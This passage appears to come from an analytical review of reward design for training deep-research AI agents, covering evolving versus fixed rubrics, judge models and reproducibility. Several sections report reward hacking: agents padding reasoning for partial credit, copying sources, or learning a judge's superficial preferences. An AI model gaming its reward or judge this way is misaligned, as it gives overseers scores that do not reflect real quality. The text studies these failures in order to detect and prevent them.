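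The rubric for any one question changes only when that question comes up in training, not at every step. The full run went through the training questions about 14.5 times in 4,000 updates, so each question came up roughly once every 280 updates. Its new criteria always fit the agent's current attempts, but the five retained ones date from a much earlier version of the agent.

### What pruning keeps

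Suppose the question asks for an overview of treatments for a rare disease, and the rubric has eight criteria besides the initial ones. The table shows how many of the eight attempts get full, half or no credit on each of these criteria.

| Criterion | Full | Half | None | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the results of the main trial | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Ends with a summary table | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.48 | Kept |
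| Compares the prices of the drugs | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Mentions patient organizations | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.41 | Kept |
| Explains how the disease progresses | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.35 | Kept |
| Warns of a fatal drug interaction | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0.33 | Discarded |
| Names the standard first treatment | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| Describes a trial still in progress | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Discarded |

The warning matters most to a patient, but the software discards it and keeps the summary table. If a share s of the attempts gets full credit and the rest get none, the standard deviation is √(s × (1 − s)), which is highest when half the attempts meet the criterion. The rule therefore favors criteria that split the attempts evenly, regardless of their importance.

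The initial criteria give some protection because the software never discards them. If the first search had found the interaction, the warning could have been a permanent criterion. GPT-4.1 can also propose the warning again later, but probably only if another attempt includes it.

Discarding a criterion that all eight attempts meet does no immediate harm, because it adds the same amount to every reward and so doesn't affect the advantages. But the agent may later lose the behavior if nothing checks for it. Likewise, a negative criterion is dropped once no attempt shows the fault, so GPT-4.1 has to detect the fault again if it returns.

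A high standard deviation can also come from an inconsistent judge. If a criterion is so vague that the judge gives full or no credit at random, with equal probability, its standard deviation will typically be about 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.50. The software would then keep the criterion even though it adds only noise.

*EvoLM* (2026), which trains a model to write rubrics, gives some evidence of this risk. Rewarding the model for criteria that produced wider score gaps helped it follow the required format, but 33% of its rubrics were still malformed after 1,000 steps. Results on two benchmarks also got worse, which *EvoLM* attributes to the gap reward amplifying noise from malformed rubrics.

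### Fixed rubrics compared

Shao and colleagues first tested which kind of fixed rubric works best. They trained an early fine-tuned model for 500 steps with each of three kinds:

- a general rubric, which asks every report to be comprehensive, thorough, factual and coherent
- closed-book rubrics, which a model writes for each question without searching
- search-based rubrics, which are DR Tulu's initial criteria without any later changes

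| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | SQAv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 73.4 | 54.7 |
| General rubric | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 80.6 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book rubrics | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 83.2 | 55.6 |
| Search-based rubrics | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 82.8 | 56.7 |

Training with the general rubric barely changed the average score because a large gain on SQAv2 offset losses on the other three benchmarks. Closed-book rubrics showed the same pattern. Even with search-based rubrics, almost all of the improvement was on SQAv2, and the average score on the other three benchmarks fell from 48.5 to 48.0.

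The rubrics may not fully explain the SQAv2 results either. Half of that benchmark's score depends on citations, and a separate citation reward was active during these 500 steps. The training questions were also all scientific, like those in SQAv2. The comparison suggests that search-based rubrics hurt performance less on other benchmarks, but it doesn't show that any of the three fixed rubrics improves reports in general.

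Search-based criteria are at least more specific than closed-book ones. Shao and colleagues used a model with web search to check whether criteria require particular facts, such as the names of two specific benchmarks, or only a discussion of a topic. About 56% of the initial search-based criteria required particular facts, compared with 22% of closed-book ones. The criteria added during training were no more specific, at 52%, so their benefit must come from something else, such as the facts they cover or how well they fit the current attempts.

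*DEEPRUBRIC* found the opposite. After 75 updates on the same questions, training with closed-book rubrics gave an average score of 64.8, compared with 63.3 for search-based ones. One possible reason is that each question combines about five narrower topics, so a single search may retrieve evidence on only some of them. A rubric based on that search could reward a lopsided report.

*DEEPRUBRIC* also tested the rubrics directly. It took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, and had a judge score both versions. The judge failed to score the original higher in 99 cases with search-based rubrics and in 46 with rubrics from *DEEPRUBRIC*'s evidence trees. How evidence is gathered for a rubric can therefore make a large difference even if the rubric never changes.

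### What changing the rubric added

To test whether changing the criteria during training helps, Shao and colleagues trained one agent with only the initial search-based criteria and another with the full method, for up to 2,500 steps. The full method scored up to two points higher on the average of HealthBench, SQAv2 and DeepResearch Bench, and the gap widened during training. Both agents also beat one trained with random rewards, an important control because earlier research had found that Qwen models, the family DR Tulu starts from, can improve even when the reward is meaningless.

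The two-point difference is modest but probably larger than measurement noise. The paper reports two evaluations of the finished DR Tulu with the same page reader. Scores differed by 1.2 points on HealthBench and 1.1 on SQAv2, but in opposite directions, so the three-benchmark average was the same. Scores could vary more between training runs, and Shao and colleagues don't report repeating either run.

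It is also unclear which part of the method helped. Besides changing over time, the full method's rubrics had more criteria, drew on facts from the agent's own searches, and included penalties for observed faults. A useful control would be a fixed rubric of the same size, written once by comparing eight attempts from the fine-tuned model. If that worked as well as the changing rubrics, there would be little reason to keep rewriting the criteria.

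The full method also requires more judge calls, since DR Tulu's judge scores one criterion at a time. With five initial criteria and eight attempts at each of 32 questions, one update takes 5 × 8 × 32 = 1,280 judge calls. Adding five retained criteria and three new ones would raise this to 13 × 8 × 32 = 3,328, plus 32 calls to write the new criteria.

### Replacing GPT-4.1 with a small open model

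Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps using Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, to both judge answers and write new criteria. The average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The gap between the Qwen3-8B and GPT runs was largest on HealthBench, at 2.5 points, and smallest on SQAv2, at 0.5. Qwen3-8B also had less information, because its context could fit only the final answers, not the search results.

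This is good evidence that the judge doesn't have to be a stronger proprietary model. The paper concludes that the method doesn't rely on a stronger model at all, but GPT-5 wrote most of the cold-start examples. The detailed description of the swap also covers only criteria written during training, so a GPT model may still have written the initial ones.

The experiment also doesn't show that Qwen3-8B can write useful new criteria. The initial criteria could account for most of the gain, and there was no matching run in which Qwen3-8B judged reports with those criteria alone.

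### The survey that came back as Python code

Shao and colleagues also give an example of a fault that a fixed rubric missed. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The initial rubric's only criterion was to mention the paper that first proposed the technique.

Some attempts contained Python code instead of a survey paper. In the published example, the model seems to have taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire, and it wrote a program to load and compare the responses. The fixed rubric did not penalize the code, but the evolving rubric added negative criteria for irrelevant code, and fewer attempts contained code as training went on.

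This example covers only one question, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training. The initial rubric was so minimal that it would have missed almost any fault, and a simple criterion such as "is written as a survey paper" might have prevented this one. The example shows that the method can detect and reduce an unexpected fault, but not how often it does so or whether it would catch a subtler one, such as a misleading summary of a real source.

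### Higher reward, worse reports

The agents that earned the most reward during DR Tulu's development weren't always the best on benchmarks. The clearest example is the version without a cold start, which also made many more tool calls than the fine-tuned version. But within a single run, or between runs from the same starting model, higher reward usually came with better benchmark scores.

Shao and colleagues suggest several reasons:

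- The benchmarks use different rubrics, some of them from experts, which may test qualities that the training rubrics leave out.
- GPT-4.1-mini judged the training reports, while Gemini models and GPT-4.1 judged most of the benchmarks. The agent may have learned what GPT-4.1-mini likes.
- A weaker starting model may produce eight poor reports, and the judge may then choose between them on superficial features.

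They didn't test these explanations separately. Rubrics that change during training also make rewards harder to compare, because two agents that write different reports get different criteria, which puts their rewards on different scales. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes the same problem with successive versions of one agent, where an apparent improvement may only reflect a change in the criteria.

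A rising reward can therefore mean better reports or easier criteria, and a flat one can hide progress if the criteria get harder. Shao and colleagues can partly solve this by tracking the score on DR Tulu's permanent criteria alone, but that score can't show whether the model is exploiting the judge. Wang and colleagues, who study judges with known biases, note that changing rubrics can reduce reward hacking but don't detect it.

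### Later evidence on fixed and changing rubrics

Several 2026 papers report that fixed rubrics lose their value during training, though mostly for models other than deep-research agents. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks, the reward from fixed rubrics reached about 95% within about 25 steps and stayed there. Rubrics that changed during training kept the average reward between 67% and 74%, because they are written to include criteria that at least one attempt is likely to fail.

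The lower reward doesn't mean the agent's work was worse. The agent got 91.3% when *DRACO* scored its attempts with the fixed rubrics, which it had never trained on. Agents trained on those rubrics averaged about 95%, so the changing criteria covered most, but not quite all, of what the fixed ones measured.

*RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write video scripts, provides the cleanest test of a single rubric revision. It continued training the same version of the model with either the old rubric or a revised one, and each rubric stayed fixed for 20 more steps. The revised rubric's lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. Because both runs started from the same model, the test controls for earlier training, which DR Tulu's comparison of whole runs can't do, but 20 steps is very short.

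*SERPO* (2026) trains a model on open-ended questions while it is being tested. With a fixed rubric, the model scored roughly 12 to 13% lower on HealthBench, and its answers grew to 2.29 times the length of the original model's. Mahmoud and colleagues saw answers lengthen similarly with fixed rubrics that mostly rewarded adding content, so changing the criteria during training may help limit padding.

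An outdated rubric can be worse than none. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses rubrics to diagnose weaknesses in the software and instructions around an agent, without training the model itself. Removing the rubrics lowered the score on held-out tasks from 53.7 to 45.8, and keeping the initial rubric throughout was worse still on average, probably because the old criteria kept directing changes at problems that were already solved. A training reward may be less vulnerable to this, because a criterion that every attempt meets doesn't affect the advantages.

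### Criteria for each stage of research

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Google Cloud, is the closest work to a replication in deep research. It applies DR Tulu's changing rubrics to each stage of an attempt (planning, research, review and the final answer). A judge compares attempts at the same question and writes separate criteria for each stage.

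The reward for each stage is its own score plus a share of the scores of later stages. Suppose two attempts produce reports that both score 0.6, but their plans score 0.9 and 0.3. DR Tulu's rubric gives both attempts the same score. If half the report's score counts toward the plan and we ignore the two middle stages, the plans receive rewards of 1.2 and 0.6, so training reinforces the better plan.

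Scoring the stages helps only if the judge can recognize a good plan. In the example, the plan that the judge rated higher didn't lead to a better report, so the judge may have preferred how the plan was written. Li and colleagues show mathematically that scoring the stages helps when the added information outweighs the judge's errors.

One experiment compared four recipes, each starting from the same fine-tuned model and running for 600 steps, which took about eight days on 16 GPUs. The baseline was DR Tulu's method, with changing criteria applied only to the answer. Scoring each stage and training the model to write reusable lessons from past attempts each beat the baseline on average, and combining the two worked best. The scores come from 100 questions per benchmark.

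All four recipes used changing rubrics, so the experiment doesn't test whether changing rubrics beat fixed ones. Comparing the finished agents doesn't show which version of the method is better either, because they started reinforcement learning at different scores and trained for different numbers of steps. The RubricEM agent's average on four report benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 55.5 in 1,400 steps. DR Tulu finished lower but gained more (7.6 points against 6.3), rising from 46.0 to 53.6 in 1,900 steps.

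RubricEM shows that changing rubrics can be cheaper. Its judge scores all stages of an attempt in one call instead of making one call per criterion, which Li and colleagues estimate cuts the cost of judging by 60 to 70% compared with DR Tulu.

### Rival ways to keep a rubric useful

DR Tulu keeps a separate rubric for each question, so a criterion that penalizes a fault on one question doesn't apply to the others. *ARBOR* (2026) instead uses one collection of criteria for all of a search agent's questions, and adds, merges and retires criteria during training. A shared criterion can apply to every question, but it has to be general. It could penalize repeated searches, for example, but couldn't require a fact about one disease.

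Other recipes change who writes the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying on outside frontier models and often updating the rubric only once per pass through the data. It trains a separate rubric writer alongside the agent. The similarly named *EvoRubric* (2026) uses one model as both agent and rubric writer. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model researches and writes its own rubrics, which work at least as well as the benchmarks' own, but training becomes unstable if this continues past a recommended stopping point.

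*RubricArmor* argues that changing rubrics respond only to behavior the agent has already shown. By the time GPT-4.1 detects a fault, the agent may have been rewarded for it in earlier attempts. *RubricArmor* instead simulates reward hacking before training and revises the rubric to guard against the faults it finds. This would work for predictable faults such as padding, but might well have missed less predictable ones, such as a survey paper written in Python.

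Designers can also train the model that writes the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make that model's rubrics agree with people's preferences between reports. With Tongyi DeepResearch as the agent, these rubrics gave better results than general rubrics written by people or question-specific rubrics written by GPT-5.

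### New criteria or new questions?

*DEEPRUBRIC* provides the strongest case for fixed rubrics. Its agent matched the earlier DR Tulu run with far fewer updates, but the two recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the rubrics. The agent gained little from further training on the same 9,000 questions, possibly because its fixed rubrics had no useful criteria left.

Training on more questions solved much of this problem. With 18,000 questions and 280 updates, the agent averaged 69.4, close to the final DR Tulu's 69.8. The rubrics were still fixed, but the agent saw each question only about once, so it had little chance to exhaust any one rubric.

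DR Tulu's training went through its questions more than 14 times, and its changing rubrics gave the agent something new to learn on each pass. Changing the rubrics may therefore matter most when good questions are scarce and training has to reuse them. When a team can easily generate new questions with well-supported rubrics, a fixed rubric for each question may work just as well. Testing this would require training agents with fixed and changing rubrics on both a small and a large set of questions, with the same total number of attempts.

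## How much of each reward has been published?

To rebuild a reward, another team needs more than the formula:

- **Weights:** how much each term or criterion counts.
- **Judge:** the exact model and version, and the prompt it receives.
- **Reference material:** the answer keys or rubrics for the training questions.
- **Filters:** the rules that decide which questions and attempts the agent learns from.
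- **Changes during the run:** for example, when DR Tulu's developers turned the citation reward off and on again.
- **Code:** the software that combines all this and handles errors.

A paper usually gives the reward formula and some of the other details. The rest may exist only in the code, if the developers release it.

### What the projects released

Shao and colleagues list what the developers of DR Tulu and several other agents have released. The table uses their list, except for the last row, which is based on that project's repository as of July 12, 2026. WebThinker is an agent from Renmin University of China, and CaRR is the evidence score used in C-GRPO.

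| Project | Country | Training code | Evaluation code | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DR Tulu | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ASearcher | China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WebThinker | China | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| WebExplorer | China | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | China | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SFR-DeepResearch | US | No | No | No | No |
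| CaRR with C-GRPO | China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shao and colleagues compiled the list to compare DR Tulu, their own project, with others. The entries have no dates, so some may be out of date. For example, the list shows no training data for WebExplorer, although its developers have published a question set. They may have released it after the list was compiled, or Shao and colleagues may not have counted it as training data.

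Entries like CaRR's can change quickly. Zhang and colleagues released the reward software, example trajectories and questions with rubrics on January 11, 2026, the models on March 12 and the training code on March 14. In July, the repository's front page still said that the models and training code were "coming soon", just below the announcements of their release.

Shao and colleagues announced DR Tulu's release on November 18, 2025, with links to the models and code. As of August 25, 2026, Ai2's download page for the weights, *DR Tulu 8B*, also linked to the training script. The page listed the same benchmark scores as the paper, so the weights are probably from the final 4,000-step run. Checking the version matters when comparing a new agent with DR Tulu, because some papers use an earlier one trained for 1,900 steps.

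The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* promises the model, the framework and "complete solutions". The team describes official reproduction scripts, tool implementations and prompts, but these appear to be for repeating the benchmark tests and wouldn't allow anyone to repeat the training.

Kimi-Researcher and MiroThinker are harder to place in the table. Moonshot AI has published the discount formula for Kimi-Researcher, but Nguyen and colleagues classify the agent as proprietary. They describe an early version of MiroThinker as using preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, so there may have been no numerical reward to publish.

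The table doesn't show that either Chinese or Western groups generally disclose more. Two projects on each side released all four items. The three projects that released weights without training code are Chinese, but the only project that released nothing is American. Eight projects are also too few to compare countries, and these weren't chosen at random.

### What the reward descriptions leave out

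The next table covers five projects that describe their rewards in varying detail. The last column lists problems the developers reported, whether or not they called them reward hacking.

| Project | Published formula | Judge during training | Missing or unclear | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1 or 0 for the answer | Not named | How the software compares answers, which failures it excludes | Training collapse |
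| SFR-DeepResearch | 1 or 0 for short answers, a weighted sum for reports | "The same baseline LLM" | Report weights, conversion of ranks into scores | Repeated tool calls |
| DR Tulu | A formula for each term | gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 | How the weights of individual criteria are set | Copying sources, Python code instead of a survey |
| Step-DeepResearch | Strict scoring of each criterion | StepFun's own small model | Which model wrote the rubrics | Disagreement over partial credit |
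| CaRR with C-GRPO | Full formula with weights | deepseek-chat | Version of the judge | Shortcuts, facts unrelated to the answer |

Nguyen and colleagues list the criteria for scoring reports in SFR-DeepResearch but not their weights. Suppose one report scores 0.9 for factuality and 0.5 for writing, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. If factuality has 70% of the weight and writing has 30%, the first report wins by 0.78 to 0.69. With the weights reversed, the second wins by 0.81 to 0.62. Two teams could therefore follow the same description and train their agents to write very different reports.

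Nguyen and colleagues also don't make clear which model was the judge. Their phrase "the same baseline LLM" could mean that one model judged both short answers and reports, or that each agent's starting model judged that agent's training. They trained agents from three different models, so the second reading would mean there were three judges.

The DR Tulu paper (Shao et al.) is much more detailed, but some of the reward design is still left to the code. Its rubric formula gives every criterion a weight, but neither published prompt for writing criteria calls for a numeric one. The prompt for initial criteria sorts them into three levels of importance, and the prompt for new criteria calls for a title and a description. The paper refers readers to the repository for the full prompts and the details of the other reward terms.

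The Tongyi team trained several variants with reinforcement learning, each with different strengths, and averaged their weights to make the final agent. The formula for this average gives each variant's share as a symbol rather than a number, so another team could reproduce one training run exactly and still end up with a different agent.

### Filters and answer keys

Some question filters are easier to reproduce than the reward itself. StepFun removed questions that QwQ-32B could already solve with a standard tool loop. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* explains that QwQ-32B shares its base model with StepFun's agent but has little agent training, so a question it can solve probably doesn't require such training. Another team could apply the same test because QwQ-32B is open-weight. The Tongyi team's choice of "moderately difficult" questions is harder to reproduce because the team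 gives no range of success rates.

For DR Tulu, GPT-5 rated candidate report questions from 1 to 5. Shao and colleagues kept the scientific questions that scored above 3 (20% of them) and the general ones that scored above 2 (10%). Reproducing the ratings would require the same version of GPT-5, but this is unnecessary because the questions have been released.

Publishing answer keys also lets other people find mistakes. One of the Tongyi team's example questions is about trisilylamine and a version of it in which a methyl group replaces one of the silyl groups. It asks for the percentage increase in a bond length and for the orbital interaction that weakens most. The printed answer omits the percentage, which is about 0.9%, and names an orbital of a silicon–carbon bond, which neither molecule has.

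The error may be only in the paper. If it was also in the training data, a reward of 1 or 0 would have given a correct answer 0. A few published examples can't show how common such errors are, and outsiders can't check the rest without the full set of answer keys.

### When a description doesn't match the method

The clearest mismatches are within individual papers. In DR Tulu's formula, the judge returns 0, 0.5 or 1, but the prompt uses a scale from 0 to 2, and the software divides the score by 2. Shao and colleagues explain this in the appendix. However, the prompt doesn't specify whole numbers, so the judge could return 1.5, which would become 0.75 unless the code prevents it.

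Two other details of DR Tulu's rubrics are inconsistent or incomplete:

- The main text names GPT-4.1 as the rubric writer, while the appendix attributes the initial rubrics to GPT-4.1-mini.
- The main text describes merging criteria during training, but the pseudocode only adds, removes and ranks them.

SFR-DeepResearch has a more important gap. Its formula gives short answers a reward of 1 or 0, yet Nguyen and colleagues report that long failures became more common even when these failures received negative rewards or length penalties. Some experiments must therefore have used a different reward, which the paper doesn't define. Their claim that such penalties don't work is hard to judge without that definition, because a very small penalty might fail where a larger one would succeed.

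The Tongyi team describes strictly on-policy training, in which every update uses attempts from the current model. The ratio between the new and old probabilities would then stay at 1, and a cap on that ratio would never take effect. But the team also adopted a higher cap to encourage exploration. Either some updates used slightly older attempts or the higher cap had no effect, and readers would need the training code to tell which.

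CaRR's repository and paper use the same value for at least one important setting, the rubric weight. It is 0.3 in both the names of the training scripts and the C-GRPO formula.

### When a closed judge disappears

A complete repository can stop working if it depends on a closed model to judge answers. The training software sends each answer to a company's servers, where the model grades it. If the company withdraws the model, the requests fail, and switching to another judge changes the reward.

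Shao and colleagues name a dated version of GPT-4.1-mini as their judge, so others know exactly which model they need, but only OpenAI can keep it available.

CaRR's setup instructions specify a training software package dated March 11, 2026, but identify the training judge only by an undated name, "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek can assign that name to a newer model, and the same code would then produce different rewards without any error message. The final tests use a dated judge, gpt-5-chat-2025-08-07.

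Two judges that usually agree can still produce noticeably different training. Wan and colleagues found that two Gemini models gave the same verdict on 97.6% of answers. If disagreements were independent across answers, the two models would disagree on at least one attempt in about 18% of groups of eight. A single wrong verdict, like a failed search, can make training strongly discourage a correct attempt.

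The choice of models used to compute the reward can have a small or large effect on the trained agent. Replacing DR Tulu's GPT models with Qwen3-8B lowered the average score only slightly, but Mahmoud and colleagues got a clearly worse model when they trained with a weak judge instead of a strong one.

If developers published the judge's old verdicts, others could train a similar judge on them, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1's verdicts. But saved verdicts can't replace the judge directly, because a new training run produces new answers. DR Tulu also needs a model to write new criteria in response to those answers, so saved rubrics would cover only part of its reward.

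An open-weight judge is safer if the developers name the exact version, because other teams can keep their own copy. If DR Tulu's original judge becomes unavailable, teams can use Qwen3-8B instead, though DR Tulu's experiment with it covered only the first 1,000 steps.

### Attempts to reproduce results

Rerunning a benchmark is much easier than repeating training, but it can still give different results, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they reran WebSailor with a blocklist. Small changes to the software can also affect a comparison. When Shao and colleagues tested WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch, they replaced the model that summarizes web pages with Qwen3-8B. This made the agents easier to run, but the scores don't come from the exact systems their developers tested.

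The best available check of a reward is a second team's test of E-GRPO, which gives partial credit for finding the right entities. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang and colleagues trained their own models with E-GRPO to compare it with C-GRPO. The table shows how much partial credit changed average accuracy relative to a plain correctness reward.

| Test | Change with partial credit |
|---|---|
| Original team, 7B | +2.2 points |
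| Original team, 30B | +0.9 points |
| Second team, 4B, 64,000 tokens | +0.7 points |
| Second team, 4B, 128,000 tokens | +1.8 points |
| Second team, 30B, 64,000 tokens | −1.9 points |
| Second team, 30B, 128,000 tokens | +1.4 points |

Three of the second team's four results support the original finding. The fourth suggests that the benefit isn't reliable for the larger model. The teams used different models and training questions, so this wasn't an exact reproduction, but the agreement is more informative than another run by the original team would be.

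The closest equivalent for DR Tulu is the RubricEM baseline, which was trained with DR Tulu's method for 600 steps, starting from a different fine-tuned model. It shows that another group could implement the method, but it doesn't test DR Tulu's published scores.

Repeating DR Tulu's full 70-day run would be expensive even with all the code. Scoring the reports on only five criteria per question would take about 5.1 million judge calls, and the judge would have to stay available and unchanged throughout.

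### If a paper reports no reward hacking

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* reports training collapse but not reward hacking. Reward hacking may not have occurred, or the team may have missed it or fixed it without reporting it.

The team's published curves can't settle this. They show the reward rising while entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, stays stable, but that could also happen if an agent were learning to guess well or exploit a judge. At least four different models judged the benchmark results, so the gains probably didn't come from fooling one particular judge, though they could still have come from guessing.

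The type of publication also affects whether reward failures are reported. Zhao and colleagues, from the same lab, describe how an agent padded its reasoning to earn partial credit. They were proposing a new reward, and the failure of an earlier version helped explain its design. ZeroSearch, MaskSearch and C-GRPO also report exploits of rewards that were then replaced or improved. There is less reason to include such failures in a report about a finished agent.

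In an invented example, half of all training runs involve reward hacking, developers detect it half the time, and they publish 60% of the cases they detect. If a paper does not report hacking, there is still a 41% chance that some occurred. If developers detected 90% of cases and published all of them, the chance would fall to 9%. The absence of a report is therefore informative only when developers looked carefully and would have reported what they found.

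Nguyen and colleagues' agent repeated identical tool calls while its reward fell, which indicates unstable training rather than reward hacking. DR Tulu's two examples, copying and Python code, don't show how common either problem was in ordinary training.

A report that mentions no exploits would be more informative if it described how the developers checked for them. If they read 100 randomly chosen high-reward attempts and found no exploit, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such attempts contained one that a reader would recognize. With ten attempts, the limit would be about 26%.
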